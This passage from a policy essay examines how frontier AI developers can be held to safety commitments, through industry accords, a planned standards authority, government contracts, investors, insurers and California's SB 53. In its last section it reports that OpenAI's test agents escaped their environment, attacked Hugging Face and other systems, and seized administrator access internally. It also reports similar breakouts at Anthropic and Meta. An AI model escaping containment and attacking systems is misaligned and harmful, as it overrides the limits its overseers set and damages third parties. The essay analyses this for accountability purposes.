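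Within two months, one signatory, Anthropic, wanted more than the accord. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) credits the accord with advocating steps similar to Anthropic's own placement of evaluators inside the company, but argues that it is time for legislation, including compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing. Anthropic would probably gain if rivals had to bear costs it already accepts, but it is still significant that a signatory does not consider the accord enough.

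### The Paris Call

Ten companies and six countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere. Hugging Face signed too, four months after OpenAI's agents attacked it. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

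Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the companies that signed the declaration promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing. Macron said participants had made commitments on three priorities: independent public assessment of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and more responsibility for developers. The alerts could be useful even without penalties, because a warning about one company's accident can help the others avoid the same mistake. LawZero, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's safety organisation, supports the declaration.

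CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the agreement lacks effective enforcement. The signatories did not agree on shared risk limits and each can still cite its own thresholds, so one signatory would struggle to show that another had taken too much risk.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body with more ambitious tasks. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, who proposed in July 2026 that the United States set up a standards body modelled on FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first but later required to deploy a model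 in the United States.

The White House considered a federal version, but a draft executive order didn't win enough support inside the administration. 李 links the failure to public opposition from Zuckerberg and Huang, and adds that the White House then told the three companies to reach agreement within the industry first. Zuckerberg also advised Trump against an industry standards body, according to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026).

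The companies went ahead anyway. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that they planned to create the body without government oversight. The table shows what the September reports disclosed.

| Question | State of the plan in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Name | Standards Authority for Frontier AI, tentatively |
| Members | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are the founders; the rules for other members are undecided |
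| Models covered | The Authority would set the benchmarks that decide this; Meta and many open-source developers would probably be outside the first round |
| Tasks | Support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, certify auditors, and clarify how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments |
| Its own testing | Undecided, partly because a centre in the US Commerce Department already tests models |
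| Penalties | Not set out |
| Launch | End of 2026 or early 2027 |

The Authority had apparently not launched by early December, which is still within this timetable.

Clarifying the earlier commitments may be the Authority's most useful task. Google and its critics disagreed about whether an "experimental" release counted as deployment, and OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about which safeguards GPT-5.3-Codex needed. Breaches would be much easier to recognise if the Authority settled such questions before a release. But *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that the plan still lacks enforcement powers. The most important part of the FINRA model for sanctions is the power to fine, suspend and bar, and nobody has yet said whether the Authority will copy it.

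The founding companies have some reason to leave out penalties, since they would be the first exposed to them. But their earlier support for federal oversight counts in their favour, because they seem to have wanted an outside enforcer and failed to get one.

Independence would be hard to secure. Hassabis expects most of the money to come from the industry, and the Council on Foreign Relations article compares this with the credit-rating agencies, whose customers paid for their own ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA addresses this problem by giving public governors more seats than industry governors. The article's three specialists would go further by having AI companies pay for shared testing tools but preventing their money from influencing the standards. They also warn that an independent body can evaluate only what it is allowed to see, and that companies now grant access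 one release at a time.

The choice of leaders matters for the same reason. The working group's possible scientific advisers included METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and the researcher Paul Christiano, though it had not yet approached everyone on its list. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so he would have to stand aside from any decision about OpenAI.

Other critics object to the whole project. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the large American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts the need for guardrails, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as saying that the dispute is over "who writes them". Cohere signed the Paris Call two months later, which suggests that he was sincere. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum also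 doubted that another organisation would help, because companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding one.

The case for an industry body rests partly on distrust of a government regulator. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work*, Gadinis (2026) argues for independent standards and auditing instead of a regulator under White House control. A president who has called warnings about AI "hoaxes" might appoint a lenient regulator, or use a strict one against companies he dislikes. This is a good argument for making oversight independent of the White House, but it is just as important that the companies don't control it.

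### Would exclusion hurt?

Expulsion deters a breach only if the company values its membership highly enough. Developers currently pick and choose among the available groups.

| Company | Frontier Model Forum, 2024 | Joint Commitment | Paris Call | Planned Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Founder |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Founder |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No | Founder |
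| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | Undecided |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes | Undecided |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | Undecided |
| xAI | No | Yes | No | Undecided |

Expulsion from a group is a weak threat to a company that can comfortably decline to join it, as Google and Meta did with the Paris Call.

In the earlier worked example, expulsion would have to cost the developer more than $100 million to deter a breach. Shared warnings and a say in technical guidance are probably worth less than that to a company that can do its own safety research. The penalty would be much larger in Hassabis's final stage. If a developer needed the body's approval to sell a model in the United States and earned $12 billion a year from it there, each month without approval would cost about $1 billion.

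A certificate could become valuable before any law required it, for instance if banks and hospitals bought only certified models. Employees might also prefer certified developers. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practices after hearing this from a few people. He has an obvious interest in this account, but it is plausible while several employers are competing for a small number of researchers. A developer that lost a respected certificate might then lose staff as well as sales.

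### Keeping an expelled company in view

Expulsion can also end the inspections that uncovered the breach, and an industry-funded body would lose the offender's fees as well.

The best approach is to take away a member's privileges but keep its duties in place. A member that breached its commitments could lose its vote and certificate and have to pay for extra inspectors, while still being required to share incident reports. The body would expel a company only if it refused inspection altogether, and would then tell the government immediately.

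A member could still resign to avoid this. FINRA can discipline brokers for at least two years after they leave, and an AI body could write a similar period into its membership contract. To make the promise credible, each developer could deposit money on joining and lose it if it blocked inspectors during that period. In the example, the deposit would have to exceed the gain from avoiding inspection, which might be far more than $50 million if the company was hiding a serious problem. Developers might refuse to join on those terms, so a voluntary body could probably demand only a modest deposit at first.

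### When competitors punish a competitor

Rivals who jointly shut out another company may break competition law, but American courts don't treat every expulsion as illegal. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply retailers had expelled a member without a hearing. The Supreme Court held that the expulsion wasn't automatically illegal unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something that retailers needed to compete.

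The Frontier Model Forum could probably expel a member under that test, because a developer can compete without belonging to it. An Authority whose certificate every large customer demanded would have a weaker case for expelling a member, particularly if its founders were the market leaders. Expulsion is a stronger deterrent when a company needs its membership more, but it also carries more legal risk.

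Gomez's fear of a cartel has precedents. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), an executive of the leading maker of a boiler safety device sat on one of the society's committees. He helped obtain an official letter suggesting that a newcomer's rival device was unsafe, and his company used the letter to discourage customers from buying it. The Supreme Court held the society itself liable. A committee of AI developers could similarly write a test that open-source models were bound to fail, whether or not those models were more dangerous.

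Companies can't assume that a judge will accept a restriction on competition because it makes AI safer. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that competitive bidding among engineers would endanger public safety.

Fair procedure would reduce the antitrust risk of excluding a company. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had made its members cut their private telephone lines to a Texas dealer, and the Supreme Court ruled against it largely because it had not given him reasons or a hearing. An AI body should publish its criteria in advance, hear the accused company, and leave the decision to people who don't work for the company's rivals. It could also publish test results and let each customer decide separately whether to keep buying, which is much safer legally than an agreement among competitors to stop dealing with the company.

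Government supervision like the SEC's over FINRA would help most, because an expulsion would then not rest only on competitors' judgement. The three founders wanted federal oversight but now plan to begin without it. Until a law gives the Authority a supervised power to exclude, publishing a failed test or withdrawing a certificate is safer for it than organising a boycott. Neither of these safer measures would stop a developer from releasing the model.

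## Loss of government access and pressure from investors

Governments buy AI from frontier developers and investors fund those developers, so either group could make a breach expensive without the agreement of the developer's rivals. By December 2026 neither had clearly done so. The US government took its harshest action against a developer for keeping limits on how its model could be used, and investors kept funding developers at higher valuations after they had missed or weakened their commitments.

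### What a government can take away

A government can cancel a developer's contracts, bar it from classified work, end joint testing or stop consulting it about new rules. Anthropic had a lot to lose by August 2025. It had a Top Secret clearance that took 18 months of vetting, a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, and a deal to supply its model Claude to all three branches of government, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

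Different officials control each form of access. American agencies choose their own suppliers, a defence agency grants clearances, and the White House decides whom to invite when it negotiates an agreement like September's accord. A president can also try to override the agencies and cut a company off from the whole government at once.

Ending joint testing would usually be a poor punishment, because the testers need access to the model more than the developer needs the testing. If Britain's AI Security Institute had refused to test Google's next model because the institute received Gemini 2.5 Pro late, it would have lost another chance to find problems before release.

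Contracts are a better tool, and American procurement law already provides measures of increasing severity. An agency can decline to renew a contract, suspend a company temporarily, or debar it from federal work, usually for no more than three years. The company gets notice and a chance to respond before it is debarred. Officials may debar a company only to protect the government, not to punish it, but the government arguably needs protection from a developer that skips promised safety tests.

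### The dispute over military use

Anthropic's terms for military customers prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, among other restrictions. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to remove all its restrictions and allow every lawful use. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two.

The limit on weapons was close to a safety commitment, because Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for that use and that mistakes could be grave. The limit on surveillance was more about civil liberties, though the company also thought Claude might collect more about Americans than its users intended. Both limits were contract terms that Anthropic defended in public, and neither came from its safety framework.

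| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gives Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth forbids military contractors to do any business with the company |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws |
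| 9 March | Anthropic sues in two courts |
| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocks the orders and one of the designations |
| 8 April | A federal appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend the other designation |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | The appeals court upholds the other designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

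At the February meeting Hegseth also threatened to do the opposite and declare Anthropic essential to national security, so that he could compel it to supply Claude without limits. The day after he signed the designation, one of his under secretaries wrote in an email to Anthropic about draft contract language that the two sides were "very close". Lin found this hard to reconcile with a genuine fear of sabotage.

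### Why two courts disagreed

The 2010 law before Lin concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. She found that Anthropic did not fit this definition. Once the Pentagon has a copy of Claude, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see how the military uses it. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had not given it a fair hearing beforehand. The law did not allow Hegseth to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. But Lin left the Pentagon free to buy its AI elsewhere.

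The appeals court applied a broader 2018 law, which covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the ruling. The majority held that Anthropic's motives did not matter. It accepted that the company might have no remote switch, but reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the military cannot keep using old versions for ever. It also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

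The Pentagon's supporters are reasonably concerned about reliability, since a commander doesn't want to discover a restriction in the middle of an operation. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. This uncertainty is a good reason to buy a different model, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch, but it is a much weaker reason to stop a contractor from using Claude for non-military work.

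Both courts also had to consider whether milder measures were available. To use the 2010 law, Hegseth had to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and Lin saw no evidence in the record of which alternatives the Pentagon had considered. The appeals court accepted that a "clean break" avoided the delay and expense of examining every contractor's use of Claude. A regulator facing an urgent danger would need to be able to skip the lower steps in this way. But the urgency is hard to see here, because the Pentagon had used Claude under tighter restrictions for two years and planned to take up to six months to remove it.

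Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. The majority's reading could also apply to ordinary safeguards. For example, OpenAI's monitors can halt a suspicious task on GPT-6 Astra, and a future secretary could describe that as a risk of denying the model's function.

The label under the 2018 law was still in force in November, while the government-wide ban and the order to contractors remained blocked. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argues that the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

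### A penalty for keeping a promise

The sanction was fast and potentially very large. Several agencies began cutting off Claude on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury, the State Department and others did so within a week. Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least 20 times what the Pentagon agreement could have paid in a year. More than a hundred business customers told the company they had doubts about working with it.

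Anthropic nevertheless kept both limits. Lin's injunction came after four weeks and prevented much of the damage, so it is unclear how long the company would otherwise have held out. The government also weakened its threat by continuing to want Anthropic's technology. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported in May that officials were defending the label while working out how to adopt Mythos, the company's most powerful model at the time. There are so few frontier developers that a government that excludes one gives up a large part of the available technology.

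The Pentagon had treated xAI differently. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Days later xAI announced a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, as Truthout's *Pentagon Signs Contract With Musk's AI After It Called Itself "MechaHitler"* reported. A separate listing let every federal agency buy xAI's products. By then the company had also missed the deadline for its safety framework.

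This contrast has limits because the Pentagon announced awards to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the same day as xAI's, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025). Officials had probably settled most of the terms before the posts appeared. Antisemitic posts are also a different kind of failure from a missed commitment. But the government could have paused the award while it asked what had gone wrong. In September, after the award, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the Pentagon, citing reports that it had added xAI late, and asked who would answer for any failures related to Grok, according to her office's *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags* (2025).

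No government is publicly known to have withdrawn access because a frontier developer broke a safety commitment. OpenAI's executives signed the White House accord two months after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with weaker wording on the day Hegseth gave it his ultimatum, and he punished the company only for the limits it kept.

The threat of losing government business can make developers less safe. Suppose a developer's government business is worth $1 billion. If officials would cut it off in 5% of cases after the developer broke a commitment, the developer would expect to lose $50 million by breaking it. If they would cut it off in 20% of cases after the developer kept a commitment they disliked, it would expect to lose $200 million by keeping it. The $150 million difference gives the developer a reason to drop the commitment, or never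 to make it. Rivals learn that they have the same reason, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion.

Governments could make loss of access a more useful sanction by writing it into contracts. A contract could require a supplier to follow its published safety framework, and let the agency withhold new orders after a first missed test and suspend the supplier after a second. An inspector outside the agency's chain of command could decide whether a breach had occurred. The contract should also protect a supplier that refuses a use its framework prohibits, although the agency could still choose another.

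### What investors can threaten

Investors could in principle impose a larger penalty than any agency. A share price can fall by 1% in minutes, and at the $380 billion valuation Anthropic reached in February 2026, a fall of that size would cost its owners $3.8 billion. That is 76 times the $50 million gain from a breach in the earlier worked example.

Investors value a company less only when they expect it to lose money, and even the worst disaster could cost them no more than their stake. Shavell's judgment-proof problem, that people have too little incentive to prevent harm they could not fully pay for, therefore applies to a developer's owners too.

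Large pension and index funds have a better reason to care, because they own part of nearly everything a disaster would damage. Suppose a fund has 1% of its money in a developer and 99% in other companies, and a reckless release would raise the developer's value by 1% but carry a 0.1% chance of destroying a fifth of the other companies' value. The fund would gain 0.01% of its portfolio from the developer, but its expected loss on the other companies would be about 0.02%, so it should oppose the release. To stop it, the fund would need to hear of the plan beforehand and have enough influence over the developer.

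Investors have used their influence forcefully over matters other than safety commitments. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, though it did not accuse him of breaking a safety commitment. Microsoft and other investors pressed for his return, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

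Funding terms can be just as effective. When SoftBank agreed in March 2025 to lead a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, it reserved the right to cut the sum to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI completed a restructuring in October. An investor could similarly release money only after a developer passed an outside safety audit. Amazon already pays part of its investment in Anthropic in instalments that depend on milestones, according to *Anthropic's S-1*, a reconstruction by Augment, a company that trades private shares. Nothing public suggests that any of these milestones concerns safety.

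Some investors defended a safety limit. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the Nathan Cummings Foundation, Omidyar Network and several socially minded investment firms among Anthropic's supporters in court. They had a clear interest in protecting companies from political punishment, and supporting Anthropic did not require them to give up a return on its next model.

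### Who controls the votes

Shareholders of a listed company can propose that it report on its AI risks, but these proposals are generally advisory even when they pass. In one of the strongest results, 37.5% of votes at Apple in February 2024 supported a report on the company's use of AI and its ethical guidelines. At Meta that May, about 17% supported a report on misinformation from generative AI. Neither proposal concerned a safety framework.

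The Meta figure understates the support among ordinary shareholders. Mark Zuckerberg controlled about 61% of the votes, so the 17% in favor was about 44% of the 39% that everyone else could cast. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a narrow majority of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet. In 2025 and 2026 the founders of both companies could defeat any safety proposal, however other shareholders voted.

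Anthropic has chosen a similar arrangement. According to its 26 October 2026 filing to go public, a company belonging to the seven co-founders holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the election of most directors. A proposal that won 80% of all the other votes would still have only about 40% of the total. Fortune's October article on the company's dual-class structure reports that the founders can give away 80% of their equity, as each has pledged to do, and keep this vote. Their control ends only after the number of founders in the holding company has been below three for 90 days.

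A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of Anthropic's board. Its trustees cannot directly hold company stock, so they would not lose money if a safety measure delayed a product. The trust was to elect one of five directors at first and eventually three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). A supermajority of investors could once terminate the arrangement, as Fortune (2026) reported in June. The October filing sets no end date for the trust's power, although the company can still amend it.

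This structure protects Anthropic from investors who want it to cut corners and from those who want it to stop. Whether that makes the company safer depends on the founders and trustees. If they approved a reckless release, shareholders could sell their stock or sue but could not replace most of the board. Shareholders also could not easily overrule a decision to delay a model at great expense. Anthropic's November training delay came a month after the filing.

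Investors may value a company less for protecting its mission. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might discount the stock because of this status, particularly if the dispute with the Pentagon drew attention to it. PitchBook (2026) treated governance as the least settled item on its pre-filing scorecard, scoring it 8.0 but allowing that the filing could move the score to anywhere between 5.5 and 8.5.

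Going public adds one possible penalty, because a listed company has to disclose the main risks to its business and shareholders can sue if it misleads them. A developer that told investors it tested every model, and then skipped a test, could face such a claim. But these lawsuits usually take years. Shareholders also normally have to show that the share price fell when the truth came out, so they have little to claim if news of the skipped test doesn't lower it.

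### Prices after broken promises

The table compares reported valuations before and after three commitments that developers missed or weakened.

| Developer | Commitment | Valuation before | Valuation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Computing power for superalignment, reported as unmet in May 2024 | $86 billion, early 2024 | $157 billion, October 2024 |
| xAI, including the social network X | Safety framework due in May 2025 | $113 billion, March 2025 | About $230 billion, January 2026 |
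| Anthropic | Promise to pause, dropped in February 2026 | $380 billion, February 2026 | More than $900 billion, later in 2026 |

All three companies nearly doubled in value or did better. Their models and revenues were improving quickly, so these figures don't prove that investors ignored the broken promises. A company that rose by 80% might have risen by 90% with a better record. But any penalty was too small to see, and none of the three had visible trouble raising money.

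Anthropic announced its $30 billion funding round on 12 February 2026, 12 days before it published the weaker policy, so the price did not reflect investors' reaction to a public change. Later gains are better evidence of how investors react. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that SaferAI cut its rating of Anthropic from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024, after an earlier revision replaced measurable thresholds with vaguer ones, and to 1.7 a year later. Anthropic's value rose by more than $900 billion while the lower ratings were public.

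Investors marked down AI companies in the autumn of 2026, but apparently for reasons other than breaches of safety commitments. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5%. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, attributed the fall to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' success in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. A fall like this affects careful and careless developers alike, and could make a developer that is short of cash less willing to delay its next release.

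### What an insurer could charge

Insurers can base a company's premium on its conduct, as the nuclear operators' insurer does, but they have little at stake in frontier AI so far. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources thought the true figure was much lower. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is hundreds of billions of dollars, so even $300 million would cover less than 1% of such a loss.

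A small policy also limits the penalty an insurer can impose. If the premium were 5% of the cover, OpenAI would pay $15 million a year, and if the insurer doubled the premium after a skipped test, OpenAI would pay another $15 million. That is less than a third of the $50 million a developer gained from a breach in the worked example. The insurer could instead refuse to renew the policy, but a company that can raise tens of billions of dollars from investors could replace $300 million of cover with its own money.

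## Legal penalties after the agent incidents of 2026

Regulators and courts can punish a developer for a breach that its customers, investors and insurers would have overlooked. The 2026 agent incidents are their first large test against a frontier developer. The failure was serious, but the victims could recover, so officials had time to escalate from questions to a lawsuit.

### Who was affected and who noticed

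The best-known victim is Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked in July. Headwaters Wire's summary of the state's complaint, *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), reports about 700 attacking agents and roughly 17,600 hostile actions. The California Attorney General also describes unnamed targets, including databases of code that many applications rely on, reference websites, and foreign government databases of sensitive health information. Agents also gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

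OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. The state alleges that for weeks beforehand the company had ignored or missed signs that its agents had left the test environment. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes a breakout that had gone on for months. OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later. Anthropic found its cases by searching old test transcripts, and its first search missed one.

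Like a Castellón farmer whose water had gone missing, Hugging Face had good reason to notice and complain. But a victim with weaker security might not have noticed, and some dangerous breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights, have no outside victim at first.

OpenAI has since told the Attorney General's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Many of these cases may have been minor, and the total can't be compared with Anthropic's four because the two companies may not count the same things. Still, the total suggests that the July attack was one of a series, and that a regulator with access to the test records would have had chances to step in earlier.

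### What SB 53 makes binding

California already had a law for frontier developers, SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Regulatory Oversight, *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements*, 2025). Its strictest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations.

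These companies must write, publish and follow a safety framework. With each new model, they must publish a summary of the risk assessments they carried out under the framework. If they change the framework significantly, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about how well they comply.

Under SB 53, a company that breaks its own framework breaks the law, even though no official chose or approved the framework's rules. Only the Attorney General can sue, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Ostrom's graduated sanctions increase with both severity and repetition, but SB 53 sets the same maximum for repeat violations as for a first.

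*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends California's approach as a way to gather evidence while AI is changing quickly. Companies know the most about their models, so the state trusts them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check what they say. Ziosi accepts that California still needs a stronger system for assessing models and better information about serious incidents. After the summer of 2026, these gaps look the most urgent, because the state relied on OpenAI to disclose the attack.

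### The ratings OpenAI left out

The Midas Project's allegation of September 2026 shows how the law could apply to a precursor breach. In May, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet SB 53's requirements. According to Forlini, it commits the company to rating each new model from one to three in four areas of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Each rating has its own safeguards.

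OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing any of the promised ratings. The Midas Project counted at least three violations and drew attention to the missing ratings for loss of control, the danger the agent incidents had made obvious.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It pointed to the evaluations it had published under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explains how its practices correspond to particular legal requirements.

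This answer is only partly convincing. The older framework rates cyberattacks, and OpenAI gave Astra its highest rating there. But that framework has no rating for loss of control, so evaluations under it can't replace the missing one. OpenAI might have a better defence if it had assigned the ratings privately, since promising to assign a rating isn't quite promising to publish it. It would then have to explain why it left the ratings out of its public reports, which are supposed to summarise such assessments.

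Publishing two overlapping frameworks also makes enforcement harder, because a company can say it was following one when critics find a gap in the other. The state could prevent this by requiring each developer to name a single binding document and list any other policy the document relies on.

If each release counts as one violation, the maximum penalty is $3 million. If each missing rating counts, it is $12 million (3 × 4 × $1 million). Either fine would be small for OpenAI, but writing a rating also costs very little, so the fine might be enough to make the company do it. A published loss-of-control rating for the June preview would have given outsiders something to question a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

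The Midas Project can't take the matter to court, because the law allows only the Attorney General to do that. Even if a watchdog finds a breach within days of a release, any court action depends on a public office with many other cases.

### An attack below the reporting threshold

SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days of discovering them. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the Hugging Face attack did not meet this threshold. The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. In the Hugging Face attack, hundreds of agents broke into the company over two and a half days without physically hurting anyone.

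That threshold is poorly suited to preventing irrecoverable harm, because the law collects evidence only after someone has been injured. The most valuable reports describe failures that hurt nobody, since the developer and its rivals can still fix the cause before it does harm. American nuclear inspectors deliberately look for such problems.

OpenAI at least partly agrees. On 21 August it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. Constantin reports that it was the first major AI company to ask for changes to the law, which it had once opposed. OpenAI defined an incident as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition would cover the Hugging Face incident but would not clearly cover an agent that took over OpenAI's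 own systems, although the company separately asked for stronger protections against models that evade internal controls.

The duty to monitor may matter more than the definition. Reporting deadlines usually start when a developer learns of an incident. California then allows 15 days, and a similar New York law that takes effect in 2027 allows 72 hours. A developer that doesn't monitor its agents learns of few incidents and has little to report, so without a duty to monitor, a strict deadline falls hardest on the companies with the best monitoring.

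Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed his earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024. For violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, SB 1047 would have set a maximum penalty of 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for any later violation. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, those maximums would have been $100 million and $300 million. Penalties of this size suit dangerous breaches much better than a first penalty of a few pennies.

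### From questions to a lawsuit

California escalated against OpenAI over about two months.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI announces the attack on Hugging Face |
| September | Attorney General Rob Bonta announces a formal investigation |
| 25 September | OpenAI announces a pause in training its most capable models |
| 30 September | Bonta serves an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information |
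| 1 October | OpenAI ends the pause |
| 16 November | Bonta sues |

The dates of the pause come from Headwaters Wire's summary of the complaint. The subpoena was part of an investigation into incidents resulting from OpenAI's operations and models, and the state was also monitoring the rest of the industry, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

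The lawsuit came 118 days after OpenAI's announcement and 47 days after the subpoena. That is fast for an American state suing a company of this size, but slow compared with AI development, since OpenAI released Astra, its most capable public model at the time, in the middle of that period. No step before the lawsuit limited what OpenAI could train or test.

Bonta's reason for escalating resembles the logic of the enforcement pyramid. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Johnson (2026) describes this in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* as an accusation of repeated obstruction. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and will continue to do so.

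A court will have to decide who is right, but the dispute shows how a developer can delay heavier sanctions by giving incomplete answers. Each round takes weeks, and the regulator can't tell how serious the breach was until it has the records. FINRA, which regulates brokers, avoids this by punishing refusal as severely as the worst offence. In California, by contrast, the state has to seek a court order to enforce a subpoena before the company faces much of a penalty.

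The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that Pennsylvania was joining a coalition of 15 states seeking transparency and accountability from OpenAI over the breach. At least eight states were already suing the company over harm that ChatGPT had allegedly done to its users. Several enforcers can put more pressure on a company than one, but none of them controls the full sequence of sanctions, and the company can't easily tell which sanction comes next or what it would have to do to have sanctions eased.

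### What California has to prove

The front page of the complaint lists the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still matter, because the Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful" business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, which lets the state base claims on breaches of other statutes. According to Headwaters Wire, the complaint also alleges that OpenAI failed to carry out the continuous monitoring its own Preparedness Framework called for, which is the kind of failure SB 53 covers.

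The two older laws offer the state more than SB 53, which provides for a fine. They let a judge order a company to change what it does, and they don't depend on the threshold for reportable incidents. They are also probably less vulnerable to federal challenge. President Trump signed an order in December 2025 telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and a general ban on misleading the public is harder to challenge than a law written for AI.

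California's deception case is based on OpenAI's public claim that it tested models in secure environments under constant oversight. The state says this was misleading because the company removed safeguards from experimental models and tested them where they could get out. If the argument succeeds, a voluntary commitment can become enforceable without any AI law, as long as the company told the public it was already doing what it had committed to. A promise to "work toward" better monitoring would be much harder to enforce this way.

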